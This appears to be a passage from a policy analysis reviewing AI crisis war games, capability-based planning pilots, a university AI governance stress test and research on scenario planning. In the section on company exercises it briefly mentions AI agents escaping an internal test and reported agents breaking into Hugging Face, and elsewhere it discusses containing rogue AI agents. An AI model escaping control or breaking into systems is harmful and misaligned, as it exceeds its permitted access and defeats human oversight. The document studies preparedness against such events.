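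Another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, ran a game with an opponent on 21 July 2026. Members of the House of Representatives from both parties played the American side. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The lawmakers weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure, according to DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). An opponent like this makes retaliation harder to ignore, but past operations may be a poor guide to what Beijing would do with far more capable AI.

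*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces another RAND game, Breakwater, which examines when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI programme, and how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take. RAND has so far offered only initial observations and hypotheses from the game.

### The reports of 2026

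During 2026 RAND published several reports that each combine many games.

| Subject | Games | When RAND ran them | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
| Economic and social effects | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
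| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Various, either European or played in Europe |
| Societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |

Adding the numbers together would count the Business and Civil Society scenario twice, because RAND includes it in both the loss-of-control report and the economic one. RAND's European report may also overlap with others. A separate report in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games with 119 players about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI.

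RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social effects gives the most detailed results. Its games typically had 10 to 16 players each, or between 260 and 416 places in all, though some people may have played more than once. The players included former officials, business leaders, AI policy experts and people from civil society in the United States, Europe and Asia.

In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment offices could help them. They saw that income tax receipts would fall just as demand for public spending rose. They worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, since rapid adoption of AI could cause instability at home and slow adoption could leave the country behind.

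RAND recommends emergency financial measures that legislators approve in advance and that start automatically when job losses pass a set level. In 2019, the American economist Claudia Sahm similarly proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. For example, if the low was 4.2 percent, payments would begin once the average reached 4.7 percent. Nobody would have to prove that AI had caused the rise. But a national rate might not reveal heavy losses in one occupation, so the government would also need to monitor the labour market more closely, as RAND recommends.

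RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare describes a scenario in which China spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI, including over lost jobs. The campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's advisers. They struggled to tell protest from foreign influence quickly enough to respond. They also saw that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without a clear channel to federal agencies.

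The players concluded that hostile propaganda works because its targets already distrust the government and AI companies, not because it is convincing. They may be right, but their opinions cannot establish how the public responds to propaganda. Researchers could test this with a survey experiment like the ones on headlines about existential risk. The claim about state officials is easier to check, since researchers can phone the 50 governors' offices and ask whom they would call.

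### Three European cabinets

Exercises meant to find gaps in a government work best with serving officials as players, because a gap in their knowledge may be a gap in the real system. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three "Day After" exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. RAND Europe ran the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

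In the scenario, criminals use an advanced AI model called FlowGPT to carry out many cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a failure and harming a national asset. Then a competitor publishes an equally capable model with few safeguards. Anyone can download it, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

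The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. A government could set thresholds for incidents, much as AI companies set them for capabilities. For instance, it might decide that the cabinet will meet within two hours if cyberattacks close three hospitals or stop a major bank's payments for half a day.

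The officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and purchasing to obtain more information. That would be much easier to arrange before a crisis. A ministry offering a developer a €200 million grant can require access for government testers as a condition, but it has less to bargain with once it has paid.

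### Games in which players develop the AI

In a "Day After" game, the designers decide which AI capabilities exist, whereas players in longer strategy games influence which capabilities appear and face the consequences of their earlier choices. In Intelligence Rising, which began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and was given firmer rules in 2019, teams play governments and AI developers trying to build radically transformative AI. A government team that spends heavily on a race may later have to deal with a dangerous system that the race produced.

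An independent party conducted structured interviews with the game's lead facilitators about 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators found that races to develop AI tended to cause instability, that teams needed international cooperation to avoid catastrophe, that companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments, and that AI capabilities could change very quickly.

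This is more useful for studying how a crisis develops than a game that starts after the disaster. But if the rules reward the team that builds the most powerful AI first, players will race, whether or not real governments would. Outside questioning can help facilitators remember what happened more accurately, but it can't remove the influence of the rules. The designers could measure that influence by running some games with a smaller reward for coming first.

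RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes another strategy game, about relations between states as they develop AGI and introduce it into their societies. Players face economic, military and cultural problems at the same time. A two-hour "Day After" game would be more useful to a health ministry that wanted to list what it would need in the first week of a crisis. Tsunami and Intelligence Rising are better suited to questions such as whether an agreement to slow down would survive once one side was ahead.

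### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies also run their own exercises. Axios reported on 9 October 2026, in an article that Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), that senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. They considered a cyberattack the most likely cause, which might cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. One scenario is a swarm of AI agents escaping from an internal test, which seems less far-fetched since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

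According to Axios, many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams practise responding to a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* repeat the Axios report, so they are not independent confirmation.

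Axios says the companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives do not expect new regulation to pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Preparing for hard questions is sensible, but the European exercises suggest that officials would depend on developers for information in such a crisis. A company that arrives with the facts and a draft bill could then strongly influence its own regulation. Legislators could reduce that advantage by drafting their own emergency measures now and asking independent experts to review them.

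### What a written crisis can show

Analysts, rather than officials, filled most of the places in Robot Insurgency. RAND's figures for the four runs add up to 50 places. Analysts, mostly from RAND or other research organisations, filled 33 of them, current or former senior decision-makers filled seven, and other current or former government staff filled ten. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

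RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from other security agencies, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's AI experts. This is a good way to find players with something to contribute, but it probably leaves out many officials who think the subject is overblown, some of whom would help respond to a real crisis.

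The designers also influence what players ask for. In Robot Insurgency players learned who was behind the attack only in the second half, and in Cyber Surprise they never found out, so they wanted better ways to identify an attacker. Repeating a game makes it less likely that one unusual group determines the result, but 26 groups given the same briefing can all make the same mistake.

Smith and colleagues list seven response capabilities and five playbooks that players wanted in Robot Insurgency, but the game also did not make players choose among them. If each group had 100 points to divide among the items, RAND would learn whether players valued a channel to Beijing more than backup systems for hospitals, and a finance ministry needs that information more than another list.

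The games are useful for exposing missing authority, information and plans, because other people can check those findings afterward. For example, if players do not know who may order a power company to disconnect its control systems, a lawyer can look up the answer. If the law gives nobody that power, the gap is real even if no AI agent ever attacks the grid. The games cannot estimate how likely a crisis is or what real leaders would do. They can also miss gaps that no player mentions, which more systematic ways of listing the response capabilities governments need can catch.

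Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing the two versions would show whether this capability changes players' decisions or is only something they like to have.

Such a comparison needs enough games to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose four of five groups recommend military retaliation in the original version, but only one of five does when the groups can identify the attacker. If the ability to identify the attacker made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about 21 percent of the time. With ten groups playing each version and a result of eight against two, the figure falls to about 2 percent. RAND runs enough games to make this comparison if it keeps the scenario the same between runs. It made small changes over the first four runs of Robot Insurgency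 to sharpen the discussion.

### Whether governments acted on the advice

Players in the 1995 games widely agreed that someone in the Executive Office of the President should lead the response to attacks on computer networks. The US government followed this recommendation, at least in outline, in May 1998, when President Bill Clinton created the post of national coordinator for infrastructure protection on the staff of the National Security Council, which is part of the Executive Office.

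RAND's games were not the only influence on policy. The Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 had already led officials to review how well the country protected its infrastructure. In 1997 government hackers broke into the Pentagon's networks during a military exercise, which gave officials a more direct reason to worry. The "Day After" games may have helped by giving senior people a shared picture of the problem and a specific proposal, but the order of events does not prove that they did.

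It is harder to find a law, budget or new agency that anyone has traced to one of RAND's AI games. The "Day After AGI" series is only about two years old, and governments often take longer than that to act. Some changes might also stay secret, such as a revised plan for protecting military communications. Six months after a game, RAND could ask players whether their agency had changed anything because of it, and what document recorded the change.

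## Two pilots that test institutions against many scenarios

In two small studies from August 2026, researchers looked for gaps in institutions by rating, under fixed rules, how an institution would cope with each of many scenarios, rather than by running crisis games. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, asked which response capabilities a government would need if AI caused a crisis. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, asked whether five Australian universities have given anyone clear authority over new uses of AI. Mengesha's team took its approach from robust decision making, which planners in defence and climate policy use when they cannot agree on probabilities.

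### Choosing a policy when experts disagree about the odds

Robust decision making is a method for finding policies that do acceptably well across many futures. Analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, the options and the main uncertainties. The analysts then use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of futures. They search the results for conditions under which an option fails, and use these to design better options, which they also test.

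According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), the method grew out of arguments at RAND about military simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands after Argentina landed forces there, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who favoured combat models to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers refused, saying that their models gave insight, not predictions. Marchau and colleagues think the sceptics asked for the wrong thing, because a model that cannot predict a war might still help a commander choose which forces to take.

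Suppose an analyst tests a retraining budget in 1,000 simulated futures, and the money runs out in 200 of them. A search program finds that unemployment passes 8 percent within two years in 220 of the futures, and that the budget fails in 180 of those. This condition covers 90 percent of the failures, and the budget fails in 82 percent of the futures that meet it. The finance ministry now knows which condition to prepare for, but not how likely it is.

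Decision-makers also need a way to compare options. In this invented example, two policies get scores out of ten in three futures.

| | Slow progress | Steady progress | Sudden leap | Average | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Policy B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Regret is the amount a decision-maker loses by not having chosen the best policy for the future that arrives:

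regret = best score available in that future − score of the chosen policy

Policy A is the best choice in the first two futures, so its regrets there are 0. In a sudden leap it scores 1 when the best available score is 4, so its regret is 3. Policy B's regrets are 2, 1 and 0. The averages are equal, but a planner who wants to minimize the largest regret chooses B.

A planner who looks only at the lowest score also chooses B. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which concerns models of the climate and the economy, describes decisions made this way as often too conservative, because a single bad case determines them. Another rule is to pick the policy that does best in the most futures, which is A. So people who agree on every score can still disagree about which policy is robust. Marchau and colleagues say no criterion suits all circumstances and treat the choice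 of criterion as part of defining the problem. An official who has to account for a decision should therefore state the criterion before seeing the scores, or it will be easy to pick whichever one favours a policy the minister already likes.

Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds policy C, with scores of 1, 10 and 1. The best score under steady progress is now 10, so the largest regret becomes 4 for A, 5 for B and 7 for C. The planner switches from B to A because of an option that nobody would choose. An auditor should check whether anyone left out a serious option or added a weak one.

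Planners can add probabilities at the end. If slow and steady progress are equally likely, A has the higher average whenever the chance of a sudden leap is below one in three. An expert who puts that chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 25 percent can both support A if they judge by the average. They would need to resolve their disagreement only if one of them put the chance above one in three.

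Marchau and colleagues describe an early use of the method in climate policy. The researchers compared doing nothing, taxing carbon, subsidising low-carbon technology, and combining the tax with the subsidy. The tax and the subsidy could change as new information came in. The combination was robust when judged by its largest regret and by the number of futures in which it did well. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still describes the purpose of the method as better decisions rather than better predictions.

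### Planning when to change course

An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of measures, with conditions for moving from one to the next. Dutch water planners developed the idea after new climate scenarios in 2006 forced them to update plans built on the old ones. They started identifying the conditions under which a dike or pumping station would no longer be adequate, and used the scenarios only to estimate when those conditions might occur. New scenarios then change the dates but leave most of the plan intact.

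The same reasoning works for a regulator of AI. Suppose its staff can investigate 400 incident reports a month, and beyond that number they start to miss serious cases. The next measure is software that sorts the reports, which takes 18 months to buy and test. If the number of reports doubles every year, the regulator has to start buying when it reaches:

400 / 2^(18/12) ≈ 141 reports a month

If the number of monthly reports doubles every six months, the regulator has to start at 50. A signpost at 300 would come too late in both cases. The regulator should therefore watch both the number and how fast it grows. It could use a three-month average, so that one bad month does not trigger an expensive purchase.

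Planners can find signposts by listing the assumptions that must hold for a plan to work. A ministry might assume that AI companies will promptly tell it about dangerous incidents. It can make that more likely with a legal duty to report, and protect itself by paying for some of its own monitoring. The signpost might be a serious incident that the ministry first hears about from a newspaper.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes something similar for ministries, courts and regulators. Agreed triggers would tighten or suspend access to an AI system, and officials would review the rules at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the proposal.

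### From crisis scenarios to response capabilities

Capability-based planning starts from what an organisation must be able to do in a range of crises, so planners don't have to predict which crisis will come. The US Department of Homeland Security used it to derive a national list of response capabilities from 15 scenarios, and Britain assessed 23 response capabilities in 2026. Planners need to choose the scenarios carefully. Mengesha and colleagues say the American list was skewed because 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

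To avoid a similar bias, the five researchers, working in a summer programme run by Arcadia Impact, fixed their categories before collecting scenarios. They took four classes of threat and described each with three either-or questions.

| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Do few or many have access to the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI begun to improve itself? |
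| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Does AI act without a person's approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? | Do few or many have access to the AI capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Do few or many have access to the AI capability? | Does AI act without a person's approval? |

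That makes eight combinations in each class, and the researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each one. In the cyber class, for example, one combination is an unintended outcome, widespread access and no human approval. In such a scenario, thousands of companies' AI agents might install the same faulty update and shut down hospital networks. A planner who thought only about hostile hackers could easily miss this possibility.

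Four classes with eight combinations each should give 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues refer to 28 in one place and 29 in another. An auditor would need to know which combinations are missing, since the questions are fixed in advance to make gaps visible. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers kept the most severe. That choice probably makes drastic measures look useful more often than milder scenarios would.

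They define a response capability as a function applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means stopping people and other software from using an AI system that is already in service. The full list has 65 pairs, and raters judge each one on five criteria in each scenario.

| Criterion | What the rater asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability (A) | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no |
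| Deployability (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessity (N) | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 to 3 |
| Side effects (X) | How much harm would using it do? | 1 to 3 |

The answers depend on when the government acts in the crisis. Shutting down a rogue AI agent on the first day may be easy and cheap, while on the tenth day it may mean switching off a country's data centres. Raters therefore go through each scenario step by step. They stop at the first moment when the measure is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the measure would still reach its target.

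Mengesha and colleagues then apply decision rules to the ratings. Their "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a response capability helps without severe side effects:

no-regret share = (scenarios with A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2) / (all scenarios)

An invented matrix with four scenarios shows how it works. Each cell gives effectiveness and then side effects.

| Response capability | Rogue AI agents | Engineered virus | Attack on banks | Illegal seizure of power | No-regret share |
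|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one agency in charge | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Shut down data centres | 3, 2 | Not applicable | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Warn the public | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 of 4 |

Putting one agency in charge ranks first because it helps a little in every scenario. Shutting down data centres fails the rule in the attack on banks, where it would also cut off payment systems that still work. But if the government counts only decisive measures, with effectiveness of 3 and side effects no worse than 2, shutting down data centres ranks first because it qualifies in two of the four scenarios, while putting one agency in charge qualifies in none.

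The no-regret rule does not measure regret, because it never compares a response capability with the best alternative. It also leaves out the cost of building the capability. Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret choice as one that never backfires, but the formula just leaves out the scenarios in which it does. A power that helped in 20 scenarios and did lasting damage in the other eight would rank above one that helped safely in 19. This may not matter if the government can leave the power unused, but it matters a great deal for emergency powers, because the people holding them may be the threat in a scenario about the concentration of power.

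The rule also omits deployability. A government deciding what to fund should probably look first for response capabilities that many scenarios require and that nobody could improvise.

### Thirteen response capabilities out of 65

Mengesha and colleagues had time to rate only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. They did all the rating themselves and describe the numbers as illustrative.

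Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most decision rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, under which bringing institutions together fell to 4 percent of scenarios and containing deployment came first with 32 percent. A government that funded only the measures at the top of the no-regret list would be well coordinated but might be unable to stop the AI system.

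The researchers suggest that if most rules keep giving the same ranking, a government could act before deciding how much risk it is willing to take. That would be very useful, but some of the agreement follows from how they defined the rules. Every rule uses the same ratings and requires effectiveness of at least 2, and any case that satisfies the decisive rule also satisfies the no-regret rule. A fairer test would include rules that could easily produce different rankings, such as one that ranks response capabilities by benefit per pound spent.

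For 12 of the 13, the raters judged that governments would usually need to prepare in advance. The shortfall between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. It was 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks, where health agencies and cybersecurity teams already exist. This difference is plausible, and people who run those agencies could confirm or correct it.

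Some loss-of-control scenarios made 12 of the 13 response capabilities necessary at once. If that is right, nearly complete preparation might achieve little. Suppose each of the 12 has a 95 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all of them work is:

0.95^12 ≈ 0.54

But the raters were told to count a measure as necessary even if it only supports another measure that the response needs, which tends to raise the number. They also rated each measure as though the earlier measures that would support it were absent. Players in a crisis game could test the claim by trying to contain a rogue agent without one of the 12 measures.

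The pilot also lists four response capabilities that existential scenarios require and lesser global catastrophes do not: containment of computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure. This list does not fit well with the other results. Containing deployment was decisive in 32 percent of scenarios, or about nine of 28, but the researchers rated only seven as existential. It therefore appears to be useful in some milder crises too, so a government could have reason to want it without believing in extinction risk.

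As a cross-check, the researchers found that each of their scenarios could occur in at least two of the UK government's five worlds for 2030. They weighted the scenarios equally to avoid making predictions. The ranking still depends on how many scenarios of each kind are included, so adding five more cyber scenarios would move cyber defences up the list. A government could rerun the ranking several times, counting a different class of scenario twice each time, and put the most trust in the items that stay near the top.

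A complete matrix would have 65 × 28 = 1,820 cells. If three people each spent ten minutes rating every cell, the total would be 910 hours of work. That is a lot for a small volunteer team, but 30 officials could do it in about 30 hours each. Mengesha and colleagues also tried having language models rate the cells, and say that experts would need to check those ratings before anyone relied on them.

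It is less clear who would organise the work. The Cabinet Office led Britain's 2026 assessment with help from GO-Science, but no body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis now, which would cost very little and is sensible even if the rest of their ranking is wrong.

### Fifteen AI scenarios for five universities

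Poudyal tested written rules instead of response capabilities. He collected 133 public documents from four public universities and one private university in Western Australia, covering AI, assessment, research ethics, privacy, appeals, purchasing and other subjects. He fixed the collection on 20 July 2026 so nobody could add or drop a document after seeing the results.

He then wrote 15 scenarios in five families. In each family AI first assists a person, then does a task that the person has delegated to it, and finally acts largely on its own. Testing 15 scenarios at five universities gives 75 cases. The table shows how many of the five universities had a complete way to decide each one. (The figure for help with an assignment follows from the totals.)

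| Family | AI assists | A person delegates | AI acts on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Helps draft an assignment: 2 of 5 | Produces the assignment: 4 of 5 | Completes a semester's work: 0 of 5 |
| Identity | Helps a student privately in a lecture: 0 of 5 | Attends in the student's place: 0 of 5 | Represents the student in an appeal: 0 of 5 |
| Group work | Helps the group: 4 of 5 | Takes over a delegated part: 0 of 5 | Collaborates on its own: 0 of 5 |
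| Research | Helps summarise the literature: 5 of 5 | Generates synthetic evidence: 0 of 5 | Carries out research: 0 of 5 |
| University systems | Remembers one course: 5 of 5 | Keeps a profile across courses: 0 of 5 | Works permanently across systems: 0 of 5 |
| Total | 16 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six questions. He asked whether the documents covered the situation, whether someone had authority to decide it, whether the rules were consistent, whether an affected person could follow a procedure, whether safeguards protected that person, and whether the university had a way to update its rules. He did not average the scores, because a clear procedure is of little use to a student if nobody has the power to decide.

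A case could pass in two ways. In six cases the documents gave a complete answer. In 14 others they left the answer to someone's judgment but stated who would decide, by what criteria and procedure, and how to seek a review. The other 55 cases were indeterminate. A clear ban also counts as a pass, so a pass does not mean that the university allows that use of AI.

Existing rules on cheating may explain why the universities did better when AI produced an assignment than when it only helped. Universities already have offices and appeals for disputes over who wrote a piece of work, but how much help is too much often depends on the lecturer. So a more capable AI system is sometimes easier to govern, if what it does falls under an existing rule.

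The sharp drop from 16 to 4 to 0 may not be due only to how independently the AI acts, because the scenarios within a family also differ in other ways. For example, a lecture and an appeal hearing come under different rules, whether a person or an AI attends. A cleaner test would keep the hearing and vary only the AI's role, from taking notes to drafting the student's statement to speaking for the student.

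Poudyal's scoring also puts broad rules at a disadvantage, because a document had to recognise the specific scenario to count as a complete answer. For example, a university rule that every student must speak for themselves at an appeal settles whether an AI agent may speak for them, but it could not count as a complete answer because it never mentions AI. A good rule for future technology may well be this broad.

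### Where authority ran out

The documents always named someone who might be responsible, such as a lecturer or a committee, but in 50 of the 75 cases they did not give that person or body enough criteria or procedure to decide. Poudyal scored authority at 1 in each of these cases, and under his rules a score of 1 makes a case indeterminate whatever the other scores are.

He also recorded 19 missing safeguards, 15 situations that the documents did not cover and 13 cases with no usable procedure, but all of these problems occurred alongside the authority problem. If he had scored only authority, the same 50 cases would have failed. In the five remaining indeterminate cases, no single fault was serious but the answer was still incomplete. The other five questions therefore help a university see what to repair, but they hardly changed which cases passed.

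This makes the result sensitive to one judgment, whether authority scores 1 or 2. In 30 cases authority was the only serious fault. If another rater gave all 30 a 2 for authority, and each had an adequate procedure and a route to review, the number of indeterminate cases would fall from 55 to 25. Poudyal did all the scoring alone and says the study does not establish that others would agree.

The documents can also misrepresent what a university does, since it may have an internal procedure that outsiders cannot read or a published one that staff ignore. Poudyal claims only to have tested the public documents, but these may be all that a student can consult to find out how to challenge a decision.

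### A quality screen that every scenario passed

Before using the scenarios, Poudyal scored each one from zero to two on each of eight criteria, including evidence, plausibility and relevance to higher education. A scenario needed at least 12 of 16 points and no zeros. All 15 scenarios scored 15 or 16 points.

So the screen barely distinguished among the scenarios he used. Of the 120 marks given to 15 scenarios on eight criteria, at most 15 were below full marks. Perhaps he had already used the screen to improve or discard weak drafts. But a scenario in which AI helps with an assignment describes something students already do, while one in which an agent works permanently across a university's systems is much more speculative. A useful measure of plausibility should probably separate the two scenarios.

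Poudyal says that the screen shows only that the scenarios followed his procedure. To test whether it can detect bad scenarios, he could mix in a few deliberately flawed ones, such as a near duplicate or one that depends on an impossible technology, and ask outsiders to score the whole set. If the flawed ones also got 15 points, the screen would have failed to distinguish them from the others.

### What an auditor could reuse

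The two methods work well together. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a health regulator is ready for faulty diagnostic AI. The auditor would use Mengesha and colleagues' method to write scenarios that vary in whether the fault is deliberate, whether one hospital or many use the system, and whether a doctor approves each result. If most of the scenarios require the power to suspend the system everywhere within a day, the auditor would add that power to the list.

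The auditor would then follow Poudyal and collect the regulator's documents on a fixed date, and check them for who can order the suspension, on what evidence and by what procedure, and how a hospital can appeal. If the documents name a director but give no criteria, the regulator can close that specific gap with a page of text. The auditor can repeat the test with the same scenarios a year later to see whether the gap remains.

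Poudyal also kept a rationale and a source for every score, and Mengesha and colleagues wrote down their reasons before giving a number, so an outsider who disagrees can point to the step that seems wrong. The scores themselves are not ready for setting budgets or ranking institutions.

Independent raters would first have to show that they reach similar scores. Simple agreement can be misleading when most answers are the same. If two people each called 55 of the 75 university cases indeterminate and placed them at random, they would still agree about 61 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

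κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters agreed on 80 percent of the cases, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.49, only about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. For the university study, raters should start with the 30 cases that depend on authority alone. For the government study, they should start with deployability and include people who have run an emergency response, because the study describes its ratings as informed guesses in cases where no state has ever acted.

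Agreement about scores would not settle which scenarios to use, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would draw up a different set. A second team could choose its own questions, write its own scenarios and rate the same 13 response capabilities without seeing the first results. If coordination and containment ranked highest again, a government would have a much better reason to pay for them.

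## Whether scenarios improve decisions and should carry probabilities

Even if two teams rated the same response capabilities highest, a government would still need to know whether scenarios improve its decisions. Researchers have rarely tested this. The main experiments concern business and transport, and they measure what people believe or recommend after using scenarios, not how their decisions turn out.

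### Wider and narrower confidence

People tend to be overconfident. When asked for a range that they are 90 percent certain contains the right answer, most people give one that is too narrow. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested whether scenarios help. MBA students made forecasts on strategic questions they chose themselves, such as a company's market share or profit margin, and put a range around each. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. For example, a student might have widened a profit margin forecast from 8 to 12 percent to 6 to 15 percent.

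Schoemaker thought scenarios use one bias to counteract another. A vivid story makes an unlikely event seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman found, for example, that forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations than to a break alone. This bias normally leads to mistakes, but it can help planners who are too sure of one outcome take others seriously.

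Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that these students had no control group, so they might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question for longer. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used a control group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who had read scenarios were more confident than those who had not when forecasting such things as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades.

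Both results could be right. The MBA students knew their subjects, so a scenario may have made them doubt opinions they already held, while the undergraduates may have formed their first opinions from the scenario. Many officials know little about advanced AI and may react more like the undergraduates. A change in confidence is an improvement only if it brings people's confidence closer to how often they are right.

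Two other studies have similar limits. In 2013 Meissner and Wulf found that students who used scenarios were less affected by how a problem was worded, and rated their own decisions as better. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016) found that people at four companies tended to decide more intuitively after scenario planning. Intuition works best after a lot of practice and quick feedback, which nobody has had with AGI.

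### Transport experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues worked with experienced people whose advice would inform real decisions. They ran day-long workshops at a US state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency, all of which were considering investments for the next 30 years. The participants included business owners, transport executives and government planners.

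At the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. After discussing their scenario, the experts divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They then answered the original questions again, and once more after hearing how the investments had fared in the other scenarios.

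At the port, average confidence was 81 percent both before and after the workshop, although the experts changed 70 percent of their individual judgments. The changes tended to follow the scenario. Among judgments that changed after an expert used one scenario, 63 percent became more favourable if the group had found the investment useful in that scenario, compared with 47 percent for all investments. Experts who were certain at the start changed only 37 percent of their judgments, compared with 71 percent overall, partly because they could not become more certain.

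This is a reason to be careful with a single story such as *AI 2027*. An official who studies only that story may come to prefer whatever policies would work in it.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose an investment strategy for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. They chose once before the workshop and again after considering several scenarios. (The figures for the second strategy follow from the others.)

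| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| 2. | 15% | 15% |
| 3. | 12% | 23% |
| 4. Set money aside for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This is the best evidence that scenarios change what experts recommend, but it is weaker than it looks. The study again had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. The researchers stated in the questionnaire which strategies were more flexible, and this may have hinted at the answer they expected. They also treated the 351 answers as independent in their statistical test, although each expert gave 13 of them.

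A more flexible plan is also not always better. A regulator that keeps its options open until a dangerous model appears may have no inspectors when it needs them.

### From changed minds to better results

Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 field study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. But successful companies can more easily afford planners, so the success may have come first. It is also unclear what a government's equivalent of profit would be.

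Reviews of the research are cautious about the benefits of scenario planning. *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) found that most of the literature explains how to plan with scenarios and asserts that this works, but rarely shows how a particular step produces a particular result. After examining 52 studies of how scenarios work in practice, the European Environment Agency warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they present irrelevant information, lack support from the right people or have no firm place in the organisation. The World Economic Forum (2023) lists many benefits of corporate foresight but concedes that surprisingly little research has tested them.

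Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable overview in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. They include Schoemaker and Phadnis and are leading advocates of the method, but they acknowledge that the field has no standard criteria for judging a scenario's quality. Some of the new studies they describe had disappointing results.

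One of these studies examined the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies had published. Most of the companies said little about how they had built or used the scenarios, and only some reported changing their investments or business models as a result. The same could happen under the EU's Code of Practice, which requires AI developers to write risk scenarios. A regulator could make this less likely by asking each developer which decisions it changed because of its scenarios.

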